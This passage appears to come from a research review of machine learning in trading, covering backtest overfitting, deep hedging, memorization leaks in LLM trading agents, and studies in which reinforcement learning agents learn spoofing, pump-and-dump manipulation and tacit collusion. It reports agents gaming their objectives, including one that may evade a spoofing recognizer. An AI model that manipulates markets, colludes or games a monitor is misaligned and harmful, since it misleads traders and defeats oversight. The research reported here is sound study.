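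Researchers often set some data aside and test the chosen strategy on it. Bailey and colleagues object that this test also does not account for the number of attempts. A researcher who keeps testing strategies on the same reserved data will eventually find one that passes, and a researcher who already knows what happened in those years may unintentionally design a strategy to fit them. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of prices.

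*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects the Sharpe ratios of strategies that have already been selected. The method compares the observed ratio with the best one expected by luck, given the number of trials, and estimates the probability that the difference is real. The estimate also allows for returns that do not follow a bell curve, since occasional large losses make a Sharpe ratio less certain. For 1,000 independent trials on one year of ordinary daily returns, the best strategy would need a ratio of about 5 to reach 95% confidence. Harvey (2013) proposes a "haircut" that reduces the reported ratio to account for multiple tests, and a minimum profit that a strategy must make to count as significant.

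These corrections work only if the researcher counts the trials honestly. They also help little with the 98/2 bet, because a record of identical gains contains no large losses to adjust for.

### Hedges that bet on the simulator

A bank that sells an option usually trades the underlying stock to offset what it may owe. In deep hedging, a neural network learns these trades from many simulated price paths. The designers score it on its final profits and losses, usually with a penalty for risk. If simulated prices tend to rise, the network can improve its score by buying more stock than it needs to hedge the option.

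Suppose a stock costs $100 and will move to either $110 or $90. The bank has sold a call option that lets the buyer purchase the stock for $100, so the bank will owe $10 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Holding half a share is a perfect hedge. If the price rises, the bank gains $5 on the stock and pays $10 on the option. If the price falls, it loses $5 on the stock and pays nothing on the option. It loses $5 either way, which it can cover by charging $5 for the option.

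If the simulator makes the price rise 60% of the time, each extra share earns $2 on average. When the score is the average profit minus 2% of its variance, the highest-scoring controller holds about 1.02 shares, twice the correct hedge. If the real chance of a rise is 50%, the extra stock earns nothing on average and exposes the bank to a gain or loss of about $5.20, which the correct hedge would have avoided.

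This average tendency of prices to rise or fall is called drift, and it is very hard to estimate. For a stock with a yearly volatility of 20%, the average yearly return estimated from ten years of prices has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A simulator fitted to those prices can easily contain a drift of several percent that arose by chance.

In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) remove the drift before training. They keep the simulated paths but change how much each one counts, so that no strategy makes a profit on average from trading the stock alone. In the example, each rising path would count 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 times as much as before, and each falling path 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times. The two outcomes then have equal weight, extra shares earn nothing on average, and the best controller goes back to holding half a share. The method looks for a set of weights that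 changes the original simulator as little as possible.

Trading costs allow some drift to remain. If buying and then selling a share costs more than the share is expected to rise, nobody can expect to profit from the rise. Buehler, Murray and colleagues therefore require only that expected prices stay between the buying and selling prices.

The reweighted probabilities play the same role as the market-implied ones in the Sharpe-ratio formula. Reweighting the 98/2 bet would raise the probability of a loss from 2% to 3.2%. The bet would then earn nothing on average, so there would be no reason for a hedging program to take it. The method removes real drift as well as false drift, which suits a bank that wants a hedge but not an investor who wants returns. It also cannot add a crash that the simulator never generates, because it only changes the weights of existing paths.

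### Backtests that leak the future

A trading agent built on a language model uses prices and news to choose what to buy or sell. Testing one on past prices creates a new problem, since the model's training text may describe what happened next. Text up to late 2023, for example, includes many articles explaining which stocks rose in 2021. The later the training text ends, the shorter the period left for a clean test.

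*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in the middle six months of 2021 and in the second half of 2024. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could have covered only the first period. The market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% and 13.4%, but in the second period the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

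Li and colleagues describe the returns as collapsing to a "statistical zero", but falls of this size still leave a profit. The comparison also uses only one pair of half-years. Two periods with the same total rise can differ in which stocks rose most and how steadily prices rose, so some of the fall in returns may have had other causes.

In another experiment, three language models answered 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as NVIDIA's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how stocks reacted to events. This is strong evidence that the models had memorized the answers, but not that the agents used them when trading.

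To test that, Li and colleagues altered what the agents saw, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing real price histories with random ones. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their original predictions. An agent relying on memory would behave this way, but so would one that recommended buying almost regardless of the news. The share of predictions each agent kept also only partly matches how much its performance fell. The FinMem agent kept the most predictions and had the largest fall in total return, but QuantAgent kept the second most and had the smallest fall in Sharpe ratio.

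*Profit Mirage* also proposes a remedy in which the language model writes code for a trading strategy instead of choosing each trade, and the system tests that code on altered market histories. Li and colleagues report that, on later data, this approach achieved Sharpe ratios 1.4 times those of the best competing agent. The model can still write a rule into the code because it remembers what worked, so results from after the training date remain the important test.

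*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) warns that even comparing scores before and after the training date cannot by itself separate leaked information from skill. Its own benchmark releases each headline at the minute it was published and reruns the agents' decisions to check that none used later information. The title also distinguishes beta, the return from moving with the market, from alpha, the return that remains. In a market that rises 13%, an agent can make a respectable profit without skill by simply holding stocks.

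But memory does not explain all of the apparent skill. The same paper cites research in which GPT models scored headlines published after their training data ended, and the scores still predicted later price movements, particularly for small companies.

Information about the future can also leak in through other parts of the system. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, mentions indicators that average prices from before and after the day of the trade, and tests that shuffle the dates so that an agent trains on data from after the period it is tested on. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) points out that even if every conventional forecasting tool in a system has passed a proper backtest, the language model that interprets their results may have been trained on data that includes what happened next.

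*FINCOSMOS* (2026) addresses leaks in the data and code. Its agents find their own data and build their own backtests, then ordinary programs check the work and fail any run that used information from after the decision date. It uses programs rather than language models for these checks because earlier research found that language models acting as auditors flagged clean backtests as rigged. It also cites evidence that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the date its developer reports, so it is uncertain where the period the model knows about ends.

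Other researchers hide company names and dates so that the model cannot recognize the period. This also removes legitimate knowledge, such as what a company sells, so returns may fall because the leak is reduced, because the model has lost useful information, or both. *The Self Driving Portfolio* uses a version of this method but does not claim that it eliminates the leak. It suggests testing such systems on future prices instead.

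Testing on future prices takes years. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years before its expected measured ratio is two standard errors above zero. Developers will probably have replaced the language model by then. If the agent has learned to take something like the 98/2 bet, there is a 62% chance that no loss will occur during a two-year trial with real money.

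## Can a trading algorithm learn to manipulate prices without being told to?

A trading program can learn to manipulate prices only if the prices it trains on respond to its orders. Live prices do, as do prices in a simulator that includes price impact, but the past prices used in a backtest do not. Buying tends to push the price up and selling tends to push it down, which costs most traders money because they pay more and receive less. But a program scored only on profit may find that it earns more by moving the price than by predicting it. Learning programs have done this in simulated markets, although some designers gave them the manipulative moves in advance and others left them to work out more of the strategy themselves.

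### A round trip that moves the price

A trader who starts with no shares, buys some and then sells them all has made a round trip. If prices are equally likely to rise or fall and the trader's orders do not affect them, a round trip earns nothing on average. Any expected profit must therefore come from the trader's own effect on the price.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a simulated market in which such a profit exists. In each of T periods the trader trades a quantity v, which is positive for purchases and negative for sales. The order permanently changes the market price by

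θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ

where θ sets the size of the effect and δ its shape. The trader also pays κv more per unit than the last market price, a total of κv², but this temporary cost does not affect later prices. The price also changes at random in every period, by an amount that depends on the volatility.

If δ is 1, an order ten times as large moves the price ten times as far. If δ is 0.1, it moves the price only 26% further. Many small orders therefore move the price much further than a few big ones with the same total. A trader can exploit this by buying slowly and selling quickly.

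Tsaknaki and colleagues first work out the best plan that uses only two trading speeds. With T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the plan is to buy about 0.184 units in each of the first 18 periods, 3.3 units in total, and then sell them all over the last three periods at about 1.10 units per period. The table compares the expected results of these orders for δ = 0.1 and δ = 1.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
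|---|---|---|
| Price rise caused by the purchases | 0.00152 | 0.00033 |
| Price fall caused by the sales | 0.00030 | 0.00033 |
| Average price paid, relative to the start | +0.00077 | +0.00021 |
| Average price received, relative to the start | +0.00109 | −0.00011 |
| Expected profit | +0.00104 | −0.00106 |

When impact is linear (δ = 1), the expected profit from buying α units in each of n periods and then selling them evenly over the rest is

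α² × nT / (T − n) × (θ/2 − κ)

Here θ/2 is 0.00005 and κ is 0.0003, so every plan of this kind loses money. If κ were less than θ/2, a plan could profit even with linear impact, because in this model an order's permanent effect does not raise the price of the order itself.

The profit also depends heavily on δ. When δ is 0.5, the best two-speed plan earns only about 0.000056, roughly a twentieth as much as at 0.1. Oddly, the price also stays about 0.0012 above where it began after the profitable round trip, although the trader no longer holds anything. Repeating the trade would push the price up again, and the model includes nobody who would sell because it had become too high.

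### What the learning agent found

Tsaknaki and colleagues then trained a reinforcement learning agent on 500 simulated round trips. One neural network set how much to trade, based on the agent's holding, the time and the price. A second network estimated future reward, and training adjusted the first network to raise that estimate. The agent had no formula for price impact.

They compared it with a method that knew the form of the impact formula but had to estimate θ, δ and κ. This method estimated them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each of which bought at a constant speed, and then computed the best plan given those estimates. Two other plans used the true values. The table gives average profits on 1,000 new price paths, averaged again over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure for the fitted models. For the methods tested only once, an asterisk marks profits significantly above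 zero at the 5% level.

| Volatility | Two-speed plan, true values | Best computed plan, true values | Model fitted to 500 orders | Model fitted to 5,000 orders | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0032 | 0.0048 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 | 0.0011 |
| 0.003 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 | 0.0005* |
| 0.002 | 0.0013* | 0.0023* | −0.1071 | 0.0013 | 0.0005* |

Tsaknaki and colleagues based only the highest volatility on real data, using Microsoft's share price in April 2018. They chose θ and κ to match the ratios found in a sample of real orders. At that volatility, no method made a statistically detectable profit. Higher volatility makes a fixed plan's profit harder to detect but doesn't change the expected profit. With the two-speed plan, the expected profit would be two standard errors above zero after about 77,000 round trips at the highest volatility, compared with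 about 1,100 at the lowest.

At the middle volatility, the agent's profit was statistically significant even though the best computed plan earned five times as much on average. The agent took much smaller positions, so its results varied less. Tsaknaki and colleagues write that the two-speed plan and the model fitted to 5,000 orders were also significantly profitable there. But the two-speed plan's p-value was 0.07, and the fitted model's results were significant in only 5% of the repetitions, which is about what chance would produce.

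The fitted models mostly did badly because their estimates of θ, δ and κ were often far from the true values. At the lowest volatility, for example, the average estimate of κ from 500 orders was 0.0001, a third of the true value. A trader who relied on this estimate would use the two-speed plan at 3.4 times the right size and lose about 0.006 per round trip. If the estimate is close to zero, the computed plan may trade at the limit of 15 units per period, where the temporary cost alone is about 0.07 each time. With 5,000 orders at the same volatility, the estimates were good enough for the fitted model to earn more than the agent.

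The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agent practiced on its own round trips, while the other model was fitted only to steady purchases. The table also leaves out any losses the agent made while practicing, which would matter to anyone training it in a real market.

How much the agent discovered is also debatable. Its reward in each period is the price times v, minus κv². The first part increases when the agent buys, although a real purchase costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues explain that this is why the agent settles on buying, and that it sells first if they reverse the sign. The rules then force it to close its position in the last period. Buying to raise a price and then selling is called a pump-and-dump, and the setup already led the agent to most of that strategy. The agent mainly had to find the right size, and it did this well. The best plan with 20 equal purchases and one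 sale earns about 0.00051, very close to what the agent made.

### Spoofing with ready-made moves

Traders can also move prices without buying or selling much. On most electronic exchanges, a trader can place a limit order, which offers to buy or sell at a stated price and waits in a public list called the order book. If the book contains many more offers to buy than to sell, other traders often expect the price to rise. Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to sell places large buy orders, sells to the traders who respond, and cancels the buy orders.

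Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with two types of trader. One type ignored the order book, while the other used it to predict prices and so could be misled. In slides from June 2016, Wellman listed as an open question whether a program could learn manipulation strategies automatically.

Whether a trading algorithm can learn to manipulate prices without being told to depends on what its designers supply. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) applied reinforcement learning to spoofing, but it gave the agent manipulative moves to choose from. The agent moves around a small grid whose squares represent levels of investment growth, and a blocked square represents an asset that is hard to trade. It can make one of four honest moves or four manipulative ones, or do nothing. A manipulative move can shift the blocked square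 out of the way. Because the designers decided in advance what spoofing is and that it works, the agent learns only when spoofing is worthwhile. That may help a regulator decide how to discourage it.

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, leaves its spoofer even less to discover. Every time the spoofer enters the market, it places a buy order for 200 units just below the best existing offer and a sell order for one unit. Reinforcement learning chooses only the price of the sell order. This suits the paper's aim of comparing how the same kind of spoofing performs in different markets. Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets, where traders can buy and sell large amounts without moving the price much, and that spoofers in those markets behaved more like ordinary traders.

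### An agent that put the moves together

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) left more for the program to find. His simulated market contained 500 traders who placed random offers around their own valuations, 500 who traded when the price differed from their estimate of value, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and confirmed that it made money, mainly from the fast traders.

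He then replaced it with an agent that was rewarded for its trading profit and charged a small amount for each request to the exchange. In the restricted version, the agent could buy immediately, sell its holding or do nothing. It earned about $405 a day. It could not spoof, because it could not leave orders waiting in the book or cancel them.

The unconstrained version could also place a buy order slightly below the current price, cancel its waiting orders, or replace them with new ones nearer the current price. Each of these actions has legitimate uses. Byrd did not steer the agent toward spoofing, but it learned to spoof and earned between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders. The handwritten spoofer earned about $89,000. The agent occasionally lost very large amounts, probably when somebody filled an order that was supposed to stay unfilled.

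No single action was spoofing, so the agent had to discover the sequence, but it had few possibilities to search. Its input was up to seven yes-or-no facts, including whether it owned shares and whether the price had moved since it placed an order. Byrd set the size of the waiting orders at 750 to 2,500 shares. He had also written a fixed spoofing policy using the same facts and actions, to check that spoofing could make money with them. The experiment is good evidence that a profit-maximizing program can combine ordinary orders into spoofing, but weaker evidence that a program with thousands of possible actions would find the combination.

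### Steering the agent away

To discourage spoofing, Byrd needed a way to recognize it in a sequence of orders. He collected about 2.6 million sequences of 20 orders and cancellations from the simulated traders, about 3.2% of them from his handwritten spoofer. He trained a neural network to give each sequence a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for likely spoofing. The network used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. On sequences not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

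Byrd used this recognizer in two ways. First, he reduced the reward for a profitable sale in proportion to the recognizer's score. If the agent made $100 and the score was 0.75, the agent received credit for only $25. Second, he changed how the agent chose between actions. The agent normally picks an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate of the action's long-term value. Byrd multiplied Q by one minus the recognizer's score for the sequence that the action would create. Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, so the agent picks the first 73% of the time. If the recognizer gives the first action a score of 0.9, its value falls to 0.2 and the agent picks it only 31% of the time. This second method works only when Q is positive, because multiplying a negative Q moves it closer to zero and makes the suspicious action more likely.

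Both methods sharply lowered the recognizer's average score. The table's last column is Byrd's average losses multiplied by the number of traders. The unconstrained agent here used waiting orders of 2,500 shares.

| Agent | Average recognizer score | Agent's daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7.0 million |
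| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Adjusted choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

Byrd concludes that the steered agents earned good profits without learning to spoof. But the order-book traders lost about 55 times as much with the steered agents as with the restricted one. Some of the extra profit may be legitimate, because the steered agents could place waiting orders and the restricted one could not. Even so, losses this large among the only traders who respond to the book suggest that the agents' waiting orders still misled them.

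In these results, Byrd counts behavior as spoofing if the recognizer gives it a high score, and he acknowledges that the recognizer can discourage only behavior it detects. The recognizer was trained on variations of a single handwritten strategy. An agent that earns more when its score is low has an incentive to find forms of spoofing that were not in that training data, which would be another case of specification gaming.

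### When misleading the order book is the best strategy

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas work out when spoofing is the best strategy for a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell and earns the spread between the two prices. Their conclusions therefore apply to any algorithm that finds the best strategy of the kind they study.

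The market maker can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders disappear before the next step. The designer gives it the objective of increasing wealth, with a penalty proportional to the square of the number of shares it holds. No action is labeled as spoofing. Cartea and colleagues count a large order on one side followed by an order on the other as spoofing.

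They call the book buy-heavy if the volume at the best buying price is more than twice the volume at the best selling price, sell-heavy in the reverse case, and neutral otherwise. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a waiting order to sell Apple stock had a 12.9% chance of being filled within a second when the book was neutral and 19.1% when it was buy-heavy. For Intel, the chances were 2.2% and 5.6%.

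Suppose the market maker wants to sell one share and the book is neutral. It can place small, honest sell orders for two seconds, or it can spoof by placing a large buy order in the first second and then trying to sell in the next. If the honest orders leave the book neutral, they have a 24.1% chance of selling an Apple share over the two seconds, compared with 19.1% for spoofing. For Intel, spoofing has the higher chance, at 5.6% compared with 4.4% for honest orders.

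Spoofing can still be worthwhile in Apple stock because somebody may fill the large buy order. The market maker then earns half the spread but holds another share, which it has a better chance of selling in the buy-heavy book. Cartea and colleagues show that the market maker is sometimes better off when its spoofing order is filled, although traders who spoof usually hope it won't be. Their later slides, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), use "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker prefers the order to remain unfilled, and call it manipulation for a round-trip trade when the market maker prefers a fill.

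Whether the market maker spoofs therefore depends heavily on its penalty for holding shares. If the penalty is high, the large buy order isn't worth the risk of having to hold an extra share. As the penalty falls, spoofing becomes part of the best strategy in more situations. Cartea and colleagues prove that some range of penalties leads to spoofing if large orders can tilt the book and a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. All six Nasdaq stocks they examined met both conditions on fills. If the spread shrinks to zero, spoofing stops being worthwhile, because the market maker can trade immediately at no extra cost.

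Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that ordinary objectives and ordinary orders are enough to produce spoofing. But it identifies the best strategy rather than training a program in a real market and observing it spoof. The model also understates the risk of spoofing, because at most one unit of a large order can be filled, while a real trader could suddenly own the whole amount. In the main version, a large order always tilts the book in the next step, though a later version requires only that it make the tilt more likely.

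The Nasdaq figures may overstate the effect of a misleading order. A buy-heavy book may predict purchases because the waiting orders come from people with good reasons to buy, and a misleading order adds volume without any such reason. However, spoofing does seem to work on real traders. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of Korean exchange data in which spoofers made substantial extra profits.

### Profits from a benchmark or from trend followers

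Moving a price may be profitable for a simpler reason if the program also holds contracts that depend on that price. A benchmark is a published figure, such as the S&P 500 index, that determines what such contracts pay. Zhang (2019) notes that the volume of contracts tied to a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it. A trader with many contracts can therefore profit by moving the benchmark with relatively small trades.

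Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay according to the price of 100,000 shares. Buying 1,000 shares just before the contracts settle pushes the price steadily from $50.00 to $50.10. The price then falls back to $50.00, and the trader sells the shares. The trader paid an average of $50.05 per share, and so loses $50 on the shares but gains $10,000 on the contracts. Unlike the round trip in the first example, this strategy does not depend on small orders having an unusually large effect.

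*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which a trader has a stake in a benchmark. It compares simple manipulative strategies with ones found by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. The manipulator earns less from its trades in the market but significantly more from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from the market fall, but their total gains rise when the manipulator's benchmark profits are included. The losers include anyone outside the market who holds the opposite side of the benchmark contracts.

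According to Gu and colleagues, the learning agent's only goal was to maximize profit, so it discovered the manipulation on its own. The strategy was probably easy to find, because an agent with a large enough stake in the benchmark can profit just by buying when a higher price would help it and selling when a lower one would, without misleading anyone about its orders.

In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, in an artificial market that included traders who followed trends. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump. Its purchases raised the price, the trend followers bought because the price was rising, and the algorithm could then sell at the higher price. By their account, the algorithm found this strategy through the market's response to its trades, without being given manipulation as an option. However, the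 strategy depends on the trend followers, which the designers had built to respond predictably to any rise in price.

### What simulated traders leave out

Most of these markets contain traders who follow fixed rules however much they lose. In Byrd's experiment, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day to the unconstrained agent and the other traders, but kept trading in the same way. A real firm would probably have switched off its program or stopped trusting the order book within a day. The agent received less than 1% of the money lost, and most of it went to the thousand other traders, who did not need to spoof to earn it.

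A trader that learns from its losses would make manipulation harder to sustain. It might ignore large orders that repeatedly disappear, or trade against them. The market modelled by Tsaknaki and colleagues has no individual traders, only a formula for the price. Real traders who noticed someone buying steadily could buy first and sell before the manipulator did. They could also decide the price was too high and push it back down, which would remove the permanent price change that the round trip depends on.

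The profit from spoofing also depends on who else is in the market. Gu and colleagues used 12 traders who ignored the order book and 12 who based their predictions on recent orders and remembered only four transactions. Spoofing can mislead only the second group. The market maker placed its offers around an estimate of the asset's true value that spoofing could not alter, and spoofing earned less when those offers were close together and near that value. A simulator with too many easily misled traders, or too little competition from others, will therefore make manipulation look more profitable than it is.

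A program trained in such a simulator may learn to spoof because the simulated traders never adapt. If a firm then deploys the program, it could place the same orders in a real market, where they might lose money and still mislead people.

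## Do trading algorithms learn to collude?

The spoofing programs made money from traders that followed fixed rules. When several learning programs trade the same asset, they can all earn more by competing less. They may do this because each would be punished by the others for competing harder, which is collusion, or because they have all learned the same mistake. Researchers have found both in simulated markets, and they cannot distinguish the two by profits alone.

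### A market where trading harder costs more

Much of this research uses a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Informed traders learn what an asset is worth before they trade, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it cannot tell which came from informed traders. It raises the price when people buy more. Each informed trader earns the difference between the value and the price on every unit.

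An informed trader who buys more earns this difference on more units but also pushes up the price. With two informed traders, each one's purchases raise the price the other pays, and neither takes the other's added cost into account. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate how much each trader orders when the noise traders' orders vary as much as the asset's value. In competition, each informed trader orders 0.71 units per unit of value. In a cartel, which maximizes their joint profit, each orders 0.53 units and earns 12.5% more.

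A trader can do better still by breaking ranks while the other holds back. Their profit formula gives these averages:

| Orders per unit of value | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both order 0.71 (competition) | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both order 0.53 (cartel) | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| First orders 0.80, second orders 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

If the first trader stops colluding, it earns an extra 0.033 once. If the second trader then competes forever, the first loses about 0.03 in every later period. This threat deters a trader who values next period's profit at more than about 53% of this period's.

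These figures assume that the market maker never changes its pricing rule, so the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. If the market maker adjusts its rule to the cartel's more cautious trading, the cartel's advantage falls from 12.5% to about 6%.

### Two ways to end up holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders in a similar market with Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-term profit from each action in each situation. In the main design, two programs each receive the asset's current value and store the previous value and price. With ten possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries, and a program updates one entry per period. The programs place random orders at first,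 then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. Each program's objective is its own profit, with next period's profit counting 95% as much as this period's.

The market also contains investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price falls. The market maker tries both to price accurately and to avoid holding a large inventory. With these settings, each unit ordered moves the price by about 0.002.

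When the asset is worth 1 more than usual, the most profitable way for one member of a cartel to cheat is to buy 62.5 extra units, which raises the price by 0.125. Dou and colleagues tested two levels of noise. At the lower level, noise traders typically move the price by 0.0002, so the other cartel member could easily notice the extra purchases. At the higher level, noise traders typically move the price by 0.2, so a rise of 0.125 could easily be chance.

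In the low-noise market, Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned a punishment strategy in which they traded cautiously until the price moved unusually far for the asset's value, then traded aggressively for a while. Neither program was given the information that it had a rival. While the programs were still choosing orders at random, aggressive orders earned the most, but once both programs had learned to place them, profits fell to the competitive level. Through occasional random trials, the programs then learned that cautious orders earned more after moderate price moves, and cautious trading made moderate moves more common. After large moves, aggressive orders still earned the most, so both programs returned to them.

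In the high-noise market, this could not work, but the programs still traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose a program correctly estimates that an aggressive order earns 1.0 on average and a cautious one 0.9, and each new result counts for 15% of the updated estimate. If the noise traders happen to buy at the same time and the aggressive order loses 2, its estimate falls to 0.85 × 1.0 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. The program switches to the cautious order and is unlikely to try the aggressive one again. If the aggressive order instead earns 4 by luck, its estimate rises to 1.45. The program then keeps placing it, and ten average results bring the estimate back to about 1.09. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and it affects aggressive orders most because their results vary more.

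Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. More noise weakens punishment but strengthens the learning error. Giving future profits more weight helps to sustain punishment but hardly affects the error. Dou and colleagues call both mechanisms collusion because the traders earn more than competitive traders would, and each could gain at the other's expense by deviating. They acknowledge that the learning error may not count as collusion under a definition that requires punishment.

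### Forcing one trader to break ranks

Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to defect for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the forced defection or from some randomness in running language models.

The researchers first checked that their test could detect punishment by running it on Q-learning programs that set prices for competing firms. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had found that such programs kept prices high and punished rivals that cut them. In the audit, the programs answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money.

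In 600 markets, the Q-learning traders moved on average 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but made only 46% of a cartel's extra profit. When one trader deviated, the other's average reaction was zero to two decimal places. Deviating earned 23% of a period's competitive profit.

Other tests also pointed to a learning error. Programs that optimized only for the current period, so that future punishment could not affect their choices, traded even less than a cartel would. A program with no rival traded about a third less than its optimal amount. When Tran and Yu let the programs also learn what other orders would have earned, the programs traded slightly more aggressively than competitors would.

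This agrees with what Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets. In the audit's main market, a trader that deviates from a cartel changes total orders by only about a quarter of the typical noise, so another trader has little chance of detecting the deviation.

The two studies disagree more about low noise. When Tran and Yu ran a version of Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, the rival traded more aggressively after a deviation in all five sets of runs, and the effect was statistically significant in three. But the average response was only 0.41 units per unit of value, which is tiny compared with the orders of about 167 units implied by that market's competitive profit of 55.6. Deviating still earned about 1% of a period's competitive profit.

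The difference may come from what the programs remembered. Tran and Yu describe their low-noise traders as remembering the price, whereas Dou and colleagues' traders also remembered the asset's previous value. Without that value, a trader can't distinguish a price rise caused by a rival's aggressive buying from one caused by an increase in the asset's value. The audit also forced a break for only one period, so it could miss traders that punish only repeated breaks.

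### What small language models learned from their rivals

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade and set prices. Their main method, GRPO, runs a group of sessions with the same random events and reinforces answers that led to more profit than the group average. They used three kinds of rival in the pricing game: a copy of the model, a tit-for-tat player that charged whatever the model had charged in the previous period, and a cheater. The cheater started at the monopoly price and undercut it about half the time, but stopped for ten periods if the model responded with a costly price war.

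After training the models, they paired each one with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. The table gives results from the first run with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. In this run, the production cost was 1 and the competitive price was about 1.47. The last column gives gains and losses as multiples of one period's competitive profit.

| Trained against | Price it settled on | Profit compared with competition | Copy's reaction to a 10% cut | Result for the firm that cut |
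|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 times | none | loses 0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 times | none | gains 0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 times | matches it fully | loses 0.18 |

The last two pairs charged the same price and earned almost the same profit, but only the pair trained against the cheater enforced that price. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid cutting its price but had not learned to respond when a competitor did.

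Even the enforcement was weak, appearing in only four of nine runs against the cheater, and two of those were close to the threshold. In the run shown above, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

Few models learned to enforce anything because their training seldom rewarded it. A copy of the model never undercut it systematically, and tit-for-tat never cut first, so neither gave the model a useful chance to learn how to respond to a cut. The cheater did give it that chance, but matching the cheater's price was profitable in the next period. A price war would have earned about 5% more overall than matching, but the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. GRPO cannot reinforce a response the model never tries, and the model learns nothing when every session in a group has the same result.

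Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience as the language model. With a similar amount, they discovered it in only one run out of 50. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's responses to a price cut with a price war and trained it on the results, it learned to use price wars in all four runs. In three of those runs, though, it used them mainly in situations like those where it had been forced to.

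In the trading market, Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a copy of itself, learned to order an amount equal to the asset's value. With noise twice as large as in the first example, this made about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would make. But the model placed the same order when it had no rival. With half as much noise, the same rule made it trade far more aggressively than it would under ordinary competition. A regulator who looked only at profits could therefore suspect a cartel in one market and not in the other, even though the model followed the same rule in both.

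Tran and Yu also tested models that were given instructions but no training in these markets. Of nine pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. None of the trading agents showed convincing evidence of punishment unless told to punish. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so larger models with more training might find strategies that these missed.

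### Two traders selling the same asset

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, found trading agents that punished each other. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods. The price starts at 10, and every unit sold lowers it by 0.002 in that period and by 0.001 in all later periods.

If both sell 10 units per period, each loses 13 of the 1,000 its holding was originally worth. If one instead sells 20 units in the first period and none in the last, its loss falls to 12.4 while the other's rises to 13.9. Each therefore has a reason to sell early, but if both do, both end up worse off.

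Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a neural network in small steps. They trained each agent only to reduce its own losses. During the sale, each agent had access to current and past prices and its own past trades, but not to the other agent's trades. All ten pairs sold more slowly at first than competitors would and lost less, though they lost more than they would have if both agents had sold evenly.

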